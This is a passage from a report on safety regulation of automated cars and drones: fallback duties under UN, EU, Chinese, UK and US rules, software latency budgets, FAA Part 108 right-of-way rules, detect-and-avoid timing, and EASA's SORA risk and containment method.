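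The new texts replace the term "minimal-risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Koopman objected that the old term suggested a stopped car had reached the lowest possible risk, which the new term does not. The earlier braking figure of 4 m/s² remains in an annex, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 amendment that set it as the deceleration for fallback.

In 2026, delegates were still working out what counts as a fault. An explanation proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would count any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain, including faults that trigger no warning light but that a human driver would notice. On that reading, software that runs too late for the car to drive safely has a fault, even if no part has broken.

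#### Recording

The global regulation requires vehicles to keep camera images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it. If that event is the impact, the images would cover the whole Tempe sequence, which began 5.6 s before impact. They would also cover most of the Cruise dragging, which ended 8.8 s after the first impact.

Images would help investigators establish what the car could have detected. To find a delay, they would also need to know when the software processed each image and when it sent each command.

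#### Gaps that delegates have found

The rules leave open some timing requirements for which Regulation No. 157 sets numerical values. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes the proposals delegates submitted for a second phase of work in autumn 2026. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council noted that the text does not clearly define when the handover to a driver begins. Two engineers could therefore measure different handover times for the same car.

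The same group wants the rules to require the car to fall back to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a safe handover. It also wants the car to end a handover and stop if time runs out before the driver is suitably engaged. Both proposals would protect a driver who receives a request too late to act on it, but neither sets a fixed number of seconds.

The reporting requirements also have a gap. GlobalAutoRegs records that SAE pointed out in April that manufacturers do not have to report a car that reaches a mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre. Under this reading, a manufacturer would not have to report an emergency stop just beyond a blind bend as a failure to reach safety. In July the drafting group agreed to do more work on cases where the stopping place may have contributed to a collision.

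### When the new rules take effect

The UN notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. The regulation then becomes law for the parties that accept it, unless more than one-fifth of all parties object (United Nations, 2026). As of 5 December 2026, eight weeks of that period remained. At the time of the vote, UN News reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185. A country can also accept the regulation but delay applying it.

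By contrast, each party is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the global regulation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country that decides it cannot do so has to notify the forum and give its reason. The vote in June therefore did not change what a manufacturer must do in the United States.

A guidance document for both texts is due for a vote in March 2027. It will help authorities interpret the rules in the same way, but it will not be binding.

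### The United States

The United States has no binding federal requirement for how an ADS must fall back after a failure. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation, including any conflicts with existing US safety standards and effects on innovation. On 31 July it began updating its voluntary guidance, and the comment period runs for a year. Proposed chapters cover the safety case, remote assistance and a vehicle's behaviour after a crash.

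NHTSA can still order a recall when it finds a safety defect, and Cruise recalled its software after the 2023 crash. But a recall usually follows evidence of danger on the road, whereas a European approval authority examines the fallback before the vehicle can go on sale.

California acted before the federal government, passing a law in 2012 that required an autonomous car to alert its operator to a failure and to be able to stop completely if the operator did not take control. The car also had to store sensor data for at least the 30 s before a collision. The law set no minimum time for the operator to respond.

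### China

China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, covers level 3 and level 4 systems other than automated parking. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A level 3 car must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not take over. It must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it may stop in its lane. A level 4 car must meet similar requirements and may also stop in another safe area. At level 3, the driver must be able to intervene during the manoeuvre, and the system can restart only after someone has switched the car off and on.

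China's standard for autonomous driving systems combines both approaches to regulation. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety documents and confirmatory tests by an outside organisation. In January, a Chinese delegate said the country had based the standard on the draft UN text and added more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

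Some Chinese cities set staffing levels and response times for the people who support driverless cars. In Shanghai, a company testing driverless vehicles must send staff to an immobilized vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. The city also requires one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or at least one for every three vehicles with special approval. Waymo has about 70 people on duty for its 3,000 cars. Shanghai's most lenient ratio would require 1,000, although the roles may differ.

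### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car may signal the person in charge to take over, but the Act does not specify how many seconds that person must have to do so.

The UK supports the UN rules and has pressed for clearer fallback duties. In the second phase of the UN work, it has asked what a mitigated risk condition is, what a car must do after reaching one, and how an ADS should behave if the remote support it expects does not arrive, a question that would have mattered in the San Francisco power cut.

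The table compares the main fallback duties.

| Rule | First response to a failure | Where the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Ask the driver, then stop after at least 10 s; stop at once if the failure is severe | Safest area it can reach, or its own lane |
| EU driverless vehicle rules | Stop without help if it can no longer drive | Safest possible place |
| UN texts of 2026 | Follow the response described in the safety case | A mitigated risk condition |
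| Chinese standard, level 3 | Ask the driver, then stop | Roadside, or its own lane after a severe failure |
| Chinese standard, level 4 | Stop without help | Safe area, roadside or its own lane, depending on the failure |
| US federal rules | No binding duty | No binding duty |

### How the rules limit latency

The closest thing to a latency limit is the allowance in the cut-in formulas, which is 0.35 s in the UN rule and 0.25 s in the EU one. These figures are only part of a test of whether the car avoids a collision, so a car with slower software can pass if it predicts the cut-in or brakes harder than the formula assumes.

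The pedestrian test in Regulation No. 157 also limits latency. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses its path at up to 5 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 0.3 s to reach full braking must start braking at least 1.54 s before it would reach the pedestrian. How long the software has to react before then depends on where the pedestrian starts.

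| Pedestrian's starting distance from the middle of the car's path | Time to reach the middle | Time left to sense and decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.9 s | 1.3 s |
| 3 m | 2.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 2.5 m | 1.8 s | 0.3 s |

The software delays that He and Shi measured averaged 0.52 s and were occasionally more than a second. Software with these delays would usually be fast enough for the first case and too slow for the third. The car could still pass the third if it slowed down when it detected a person at the kerb.

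Another indirect limit comes from the regulation's definition of detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognize a target and generate a control signal. If the software takes 0.5 s longer to produce that signal, a car traveling at 130 km/h gets 18 m closer to the target. The manufacturer has to base the system's maximum speed on this range, so slower software should lower that maximum.

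The newer texts are less specific about timing. The EU's original definition of operational functions, such as steering within a lane, referred to "a time constant of milliseconds". The 2026 amendment replaced this with a reference to real-time control. The UN texts also describe driving as a real-time task, and a November 2026 draft of their guidance explains the term. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the explanation allows the ADS to combine sensor data with other information, such as maps. It therefore concerns the kind of information a car may use. The guidance could not set a binding time limit anyway.

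### The case for numerical limits

Numerical requirements give manufacturers and authorities the same target. If a driver must have ten seconds to take over, a tester can check this with a stopwatch, and a company cannot argue that its drivers need only four. Such requirements also protect careful companies from competitors that would save money with a slower computer or a weaker backup.

A safety case is harder to check because the manufacturer knows far more about its software than the authority does. It is hard to judge, for example, how many tests are enough. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on what "sufficient" testing of the fallback response means. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the Commission would ask manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and would remove references to statistical methods for choosing a sample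 size. After 30 tests without a failure, an authority could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 10%, so it would know little about rare timing faults.

The UK has also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement. Authorities in different countries might fill those gaps differently, and a manufacturer could then apply to the most lenient authority.

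### The case for flexible rules

The strongest reason to avoid a single latency limit is that the safe delay depends on the scene. For a car following another at 60 km/h, a limit of 0.4 s would suit a gap of 15 m but rule out slower software that is safe at 26.7 m. A limit of 0.9 s would be too long at 15 m.

A strict time limit might also lead a manufacturer to choose a fast network that detects people too late, as the network with the shortest deadline did in one of Gog and colleagues' simulations.

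Numerical limits can also become outdated. Regulation No. 157 first limited cars to 60 km/h and later allowed 130 km/h. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says that governments took about ten years to finalize the new global regulation. A latency limit written at the start of that period would predate the large neural driving models that companies now test.

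Those models also make a safety argument harder to assess. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements. It is concerned that engineers cannot easily reproduce the model's decisions or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through a management system, partly so that manufacturers would not need a new approval for every model update. That would let companies fix faults sooner, but they should still have to remeasure the total delay before each release.

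### Limits that the manufacturer declares

Regulators can combine the two approaches by requiring each manufacturer to declare its limits and prove that the vehicle meets them. Regulation No. 157 already requires this for detection range and for the failures that trigger an immediate stop. The UN rules could extend the requirement to timing, with manufacturers declaring how quickly a car reacts, detects a late result and completes an emergency stop. The authority could then use fault injection to test each claim and check that the car's speed and following distance allow for the declared delay.

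Such a rule would let a slow delivery vehicle use slower software than a motorway car. It would also make failures easier to investigate if the car recorded the age of the sensor data used for each command. But a manufacturer could declare a long delay and claim that prediction makes up for it, so the authority would still need tests in which a pedestrian or another car does something unexpected.

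Measures from ordinary driving could provide a further check. European Commission researchers tested simple indicators of danger on a US dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation, following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A sudden rise in close calls after an update could therefore alert the authority before anyone is hurt, although these measures would not identify latency as the cause.

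The drafting group begins its second phase in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its proposed mandate allows for at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the June texts as the start of a framework that will need further refinement.

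## Requirements for drones

Aviation rules have long relied on a pilot in the cockpit who looks out for other aircraft and avoids them. A drone several kilometres from its operator has no one on board to do this, and its fastest control loops run too quickly for a remote pilot to correct, even with a perfect view. Regulators therefore limit where the drone may fly, how often it may fail and how far it may travel after a failure, and they require it to detect at least some other aircraft. The United States has proposed a general rule for such flights, while European authorities assess the risk of each operation.

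### The US proposal

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for flying drones beyond the operator's line of sight. Operators currently need individual waivers or exemptions to do this. FAA (2025) describes the rules as performance-based, meaning they mostly specify results and let companies choose the technology.

Under the FAA's proposed rules, drones would generally have to stay below 400 feet (122 m) and could not carry people. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the other main limits, including a top speed of 87 knots (45 m/s). A company with a permit could deliver packages using up to 100 active drones of up to 55 lb (25 kg) each, but not over the two most densely populated of five categories of area. To exceed the permit's limits, it would need an operating certificate, which brings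 closer supervision.

A flight coordinator would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry increasingly relies on technology rather than human intervention for safe flight. Coordinators would give high-level commands instead of steering. According to DLA Piper (2025), commenters objected that this would remove a human safeguard and ground operators who depend on skilled pilots. Aloft, a drone company, told the FAA that most flights beyond line of sight today combine automation with human control.

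Manual control can't replace failed stabilization. It can help with slower problems, such as an obstructed landing site, though a command to hover or land elsewhere would often be enough. The case for manual control is stronger for work such as inspecting a damaged bridge, where a skilled pilot may have to choose a path that the software cannot plan.

#### Lost links, testing and reports

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency's proposal would require operators to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for losing contact with a drone. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticizes the proposal for not defining "adequate" and suggests a link that works more than 99% of the time with a latency of at most 250 ms.

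A drone flying at 87 knots travels 11 m during a 250 ms delay. But a link that works 99% of the time can be down for 36 s in an hour, long enough for the drone to travel 1.6 km. What the drone is programmed to do when it loses the link therefore matters more than the latency limit, especially if the coordinator only sends new destinations.

Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards accepted by the FAA and declare that the drones comply, instead of going through traditional airworthiness certification. This would make approval faster, but the strength of the evidence depends on standards that the proposal does not contain.

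Operators would have to report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorized area. They would also have to report any flight that causes more than $500 of property damage. They would apparently not have to report a computer that froze for 50 ms without any of these consequences, so the FAA could miss early signs of a timing fault.

#### Progress of the rule

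The FAA had not published the final rule by 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The White House office that reviews regulations has had it since 10 July. The law requires publication by 7 December, 16 months after the proposal. An executive order had set an earlier deadline, which passed in April. The text under review is not public, so it is not yet known what the FAA has changed.

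### Who has to give way

Under current US rules, small drones must give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would change this for crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Many aircraft already broadcast theirs at least once a second with a transmitter called ADS-B Out. The FAA would also accept electronic conspicuity devices, which can be portable and cheaper.

The table is based on the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), except for the last row, which reflects a dispute about the wording.

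| Situation | Who would give way |
|---|---|
| The crewed aircraft broadcasts its position | Drone |
| The crewed aircraft is using an airport or heliport | Drone |
| Class B or C airspace, around busy airports | Drone |
| Over the most densely populated areas | Drone |
| Elsewhere, if the crewed aircraft does not broadcast | Crewed aircraft |
| Close to power lines and similar structures | Unclear |

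Drones would have to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position, but only in Class B or C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A delivery drone with an ordinary permit could not fly over those populated areas, so it would not need a sensor for such aircraft outside Class B and C airspace.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed right of way. Some commenters argued that the sensors needed to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position are too expensive and not proven enough. Many supported wider use of position broadcasts, and some thought the only workable solution was to require them from all low-flying aircraft. Others replied that drone companies are the newcomers and should bear more of the cost.

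AOPA (2025), an association of aircraft owners and pilots, wants priority to depend on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre. Agricultural pilots are particularly concerned because they often fly near power lines. NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from their US association, says the proposal would create "shielded areas", including the space within 50 feet (15 m) of a power line. The association first understood that drones would always have priority there. NAAA (2026) identifies a worse problem. One clause exempts the drone from giving way in a shielded area, but another still gives priority to a crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, so the pilot and the drone operator could each expect the other to give way.

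The pilot of a crewed aircraft may be unable to see a drone in time to avoid it. An FAA advisory circular on avoiding collisions allows 12.5 s for a pilot to react: 6.1 s to see another aircraft and recognize the collision course, 4 s to decide, and 2.4 s for the pilot's hands and the aircraft to respond. In that time, a light aircraft flying at 60 m/s and a drone flying head-on towards it at 25 m/s close 1,063 m. At that distance, a drone 2 m across looks as small as a 2 mm dot about a metre away.

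Electronic signals would not help the pilot either, because the drones would not transmit ADS-B. EAA, an association of recreational pilots, points out in an analysis cited by General Aviation News (2025) that the proposed drone traffic service separates drones only from each other. In *Part 108*, VAI, a helicopter industry group, asks the FAA to audit the companies that provide such services.

Crewed aviation argues persuasively that a duty to give way does little for safety if the pilot cannot detect the drone. But leaving the duty with the drone would not work either if it cannot detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) argues that if every aircraft shared its position, drones could avoid them all and the right-of-way rules would not need to change. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position,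 below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost.

In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for 14 days on position broadcasts and right of way. It asked what devices are available and whether they can warn the pilot of a malfunction. A pilot whose device failed without warning would lose right of way and not know it.

The FAA also asked whether the other devices should meet the same performance requirements as ADS-B Out, which include a rare explicit latency limit. The aircraft must transmit each position within 2 s of measuring it and correct the position for its own movement during all but 0.6 s of that delay. An aircraft flying at 60 m/s travels 36 m in 0.6 s, and the drone can allow for an error of that size by keeping a greater distance.

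### Detect-and-avoid as a time budget

A detect-and-avoid system does the work of a pilot looking out of the window. It has to detect another aircraft, track it, decide what to do, send the command to the drone if the decision is made on the ground, and complete the manoeuvre before the two aircraft come too close.

Under ASTM F3442, an industry standard for smaller drones flying at less than 100 knots, a drone is no longer "well clear" of a crewed aircraft when it is within 2,000 feet (610 m) horizontally and 250 feet (76 m) vertically. The standard defines a near mid-air collision as an encounter within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically.

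Suppose a drone flying at 25 m/s meets a light aircraft flying at 60 m/s, head-on and at the same height. The drone can accelerate downwards at 3 m/s² until it is descending at 5 m/s. The table shows an illustrative budget for getting 30 m below the aircraft.

| Step | Time | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the aircraft | 1.0 s | 85 m |
| Track its speed and direction | 2.0 s | 170 m |
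| Decide how to avoid it | 1.0 s | 85 m |
| Communicate the command to the drone | 0.5 s | 43 m |
| Manoeuvre | 7.0 s | 595 m |
| **Total** | **11.5 s** | **978 m** |

The drone has to finish the manoeuvre before the horizontal gap falls to 152 m, so its sensor must detect the aircraft at least 1.13 km away. If a coordinator took 5 s to approve the manoeuvre, the sensor would need another 425 m of range. Making the decision on board would reduce the required range by 43 m, while doubling the maximum rate of descent to 10 m/s would reduce it by almost 200 m. A software delay of a few milliseconds matters much less for this manoeuvre than for stabilization.

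Staying well clear takes longer. Descending 76 m would take 16 s, which raises the required detection range to about 2.4 km. A drone flying at 60 m cannot descend that far, and climbing 76 m would take it above the 400-foot limit. It would have to turn early or combine a turn with a change of height.

F3442 limits how much risk may remain when a drone uses a detect-and-avoid system. Its risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It uses a similar ratio for loss of well clear.

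| Other aircraft | Highest ratio, near mid-air collision | Highest ratio, loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Does not broadcast | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A system can therefore meet the standard even if it fails to prevent 30 out of 100 near mid-air collisions with silent aircraft. If a drone without the system would have one near mid-air collision every 10,000 hours, a ratio of 0.30 reduces this to one about every 33,000 hours. The operator still has to choose routes where encounters with these aircraft are rare.

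The ratio measures the result of whole encounters, so it includes the effect of every delay but sets no separate limit on any of them. A drone with slow software can pass if its sensor has a longer range. But a ratio averaged over many encounters can hide poor performance against the fastest aircraft, so testers should also examine results by closing speed.

ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA developed for small drones, chooses avoidance manoeuvres automatically. Its developers modelled encounters in which neither aircraft's future movement is certain, and calculated in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. They assigned a very high penalty to a collision and a smaller one to an unnecessary manoeuvre. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft about once a second and looks up the best action in stored tables.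 It can recommend a turn, a climb or a descent.

Looking up a manoeuvre takes little computing time, which makes the delay easier to bound than if the drone searched for one during the encounter. But the system decides only once per second, and two drones flying toward each other at 20 m/s each close 40 m in that time, so it has to act several cycles before they would collide.

Companies can build to F3442 and ACAS sXu, but neither determines which equipment the FAA will accept. Aerospace America reported that drone operators were asking how Part 108 would require them to stay clear of other aircraft, and with what equipment.

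### Europe's risk method

In the European Union, operators planning a medium-risk drone flight normally have to assess its risk and obtain an authorization. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. SORA assigns each operation one of six Specific Assurance and Integrity Levels (SAIL) and recommends safety objectives for each level (JARUS, 2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted SORA version 2.5 in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and kept version 2.0 in force alongside it.

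The level depends on the ground risk class and the air risk class. The ground risk class rises with the drone's size and speed and with the number of people below. Operators can lower it, for example by showing that most people will be indoors or by fitting a parachute. The air risk class runs from a, where the drone is extremely unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft, to d, where encounters are frequent. The table gives the main part of the SAIL matrix, which CAA Norway uses in its online calculator.

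| Air risk class | Final ground risk 3 | Final ground risk 4 | Final ground risk 5 | Final ground risk 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V |
| c | SAIL IV | SAIL IV | SAIL IV | SAIL V |
| d | SAIL VI | SAIL VI | SAIL VI | SAIL VI |

EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out a maximum rate of losing control for each SAIL level. The limit is once in 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III, and it falls by a factor of ten with each higher level.

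#### A delivery drone over a suburb

Under SORA, a delivery drone 2 m across that flies at up to 25 m/s over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre has an initial ground risk class of 6. If the operator shows that buildings shelter most people and fits a good enough parachute, each measure lowers the class by one, giving a final ground risk class of 4.

In uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet over a built-up area, the air risk class normally starts at c, so the operation is at SAIL IV. If the operator can lower the class to b by showing that crewed aircraft rarely use that airspace, the operation drops to SAIL III, which allows a rate of loss of control ten times higher.

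If the company flew 100 of these drones for five hours a day, it would lose control of one every two days at the SAIL III limit and one every 20 days at the SAIL IV limit. These are limits rather than expected results, but they show how much the method relies on the parachute and on people being indoors.

A rough calculation shows why this can still be acceptable. If a falling drone could kill anyone within an area of 30 m², that area would contain 0.09 people on average. If nine in ten are indoors and the parachute prevents nine in ten of the remaining deaths, each loss of control causes 0.0009 deaths on average. At one loss per 1,000 hours, the rate is 9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, just below SORA's target of one in a million. If the parachute never opened, the rate would be nine times the target.

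The figures for air risk have a weaker basis. According to EASA slides, version 2.5 of SORA takes a quantitative approach to ground risk, but the annexes on air risk stayed the same for lack of time. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, which adapts SORA for Britain, mentions work with JARUS to update the accident data and check the underlying assumptions.

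### Keeping a failed drone inside its area

SORA also requires containment, because even if the average risk over the planned route is low, a faulty drone could fly on to a crowded stadium. The operator defines an operational volume, which is the planned flight area plus extra space around it for handling problems. A ground risk buffer surrounds this volume to allow for a drone that falls just outside it.

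Delay makes both areas larger. *SORA risk assessment*, from the Finnish authority Traficom, tells applicants to account for latencies, navigation errors and map errors when they determine the operational volume. If the delivery drone flies off its route at 25 m/s and a monitor takes 0.5 s to respond, the drone travels 12.5 m in that time. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 62.5 m, so the extra space has to be at least 75 m wide.

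If braking fails, the last resort is to cut the motors. From a height of 60 m, the drone falls for 3.5 s and, ignoring air resistance, travels another 87 m horizontally. With a 0.5 s delay in cutting the motors, it could land 100 m outside the operational volume. Traficom accepts a buffer at least as wide as the drone's flying height, which would be 60 m here. For a rotary-wing drone, it also accepts a buffer based on a calculation of the fall, which gives better protection in this example.

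Under the basic containment rule in SORA 2.0, reproduced in Drones VIP's *SORA Risk Assessment Process Part 2* (2024), no probable failure of the drone or a supporting system may take the drone outside the operational volume. "Probable" means likely to happen at least once in the system's life. Under the enhanced rule, which applies where the surroundings are more vulnerable, no single failure, however unlikely, may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. Any software whose errors could cause this must also be developed to a recognized standard.

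Under the enhanced rule, the drone needs a separate device that can end the flight, with its own processor and power. If the autopilot both steers the drone and checks the boundary, one frozen processor can disable both functions. If the autopilot and the separate device use the same satellite receiver, a wrong position could make both calculate that the drone is still inside the boundary after it has left. The separate device then needs another source of position, or at least a way to detect that the receiver is wrong.

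Version 2.5 replaced the two types of containment with three levels of robustness. EASA slides show that it also moved the containment step ahead of the safety objectives. Unmanned Airspace reports that it relaxed some containment requirements but required population density maps. Relaxing containment requirements may be reasonable for a light drone surrounded by fields, but the operator has to check what lies beyond the buffer as well as beneath the route.

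### Machine learning and human oversight

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on machine learning in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers systems that assist a person (level 1) or work in a team with a person (level 2). EASA left systems with more autonomy (level 3) for later.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, a precursor to the proposal, applies the idea of an operational design domain to the neural network itself. Developers define the range of inputs for which they have shown the network works. During operation, the system monitors whether its inputs stay in that range and its outputs stay acceptable, and alerts the user if they do not. The user needs training in how to respond.

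If a drone uses a camera to find other aircraft, the monitor might detect that the sun is shining into the lens. A person who is warned of this can delay the next flight or choose another route. But if an aircraft is already approaching, the drone in the head-on example has only 11.5 s from detection to the end of the manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre itself takes most of that time. The drone so needs an automatic response to the warning, such as descending or landing, which runtime assurance provides. The kind of human oversight that EASA describes for level 2 is therefore better suited to decisions about routes than to last-second avoidance.

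Developers can verify some small networks before flight, which lets them rely less on monitoring. Stanford researchers compressed the roughly 2 GB of decision tables in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for larger drones, into neural networks of less than 3 MB. They then proved that some networks always give suitable advice in certain types of encounter. The proofs were possible because each network had only five inputs, such as distance and speed. Networks that detect aircraft in camera images are harder to verify because they have millions of inputs and nobody can list every image that contains an aircraft.

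### How the drone rules differ from road rules

SORA specifies failure rates and independence more directly than the main road rules do. The UN texts of 2026 let a carmaker choose the response to a failure and justify it in a safety case. A drone operator must also present evidence, but the SAIL and containment level determine much of what that evidence must show.

The numerical targets for drones are not necessarily stricter than those for road vehicles. SORA's target is at most one death on the ground per million flight hours, while the indicative EU figure for automated road vehicles is one death per ten million hours of operation. The two figures cover different groups of victims, and a drone may make far more deliveries in an hour than a road vehicle, so comparing them does not show which is safer for the same job.

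Drone operators can sometimes use containment, planning for a crash in an empty buffer, but this has no close equivalent on the road, where a car usually has other road users within a few metres. A car can usually end an emergency by stopping, whereas a drone has to stay stable until it lands. Landing from 60 m at 3 m/s takes 20 s, during which an 800-hertz stabilization loop has to run 16,000 times.

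A drone also needs somewhere to land. If a battery fault leaves it with 60 s of power, and landing takes 20 s, it has at most 40 s to reach a landing place. At 15 m/s in still air, it can fly up to 600 m in that time. The operator therefore has to plan the route so that a clear landing place is always within 600 m.
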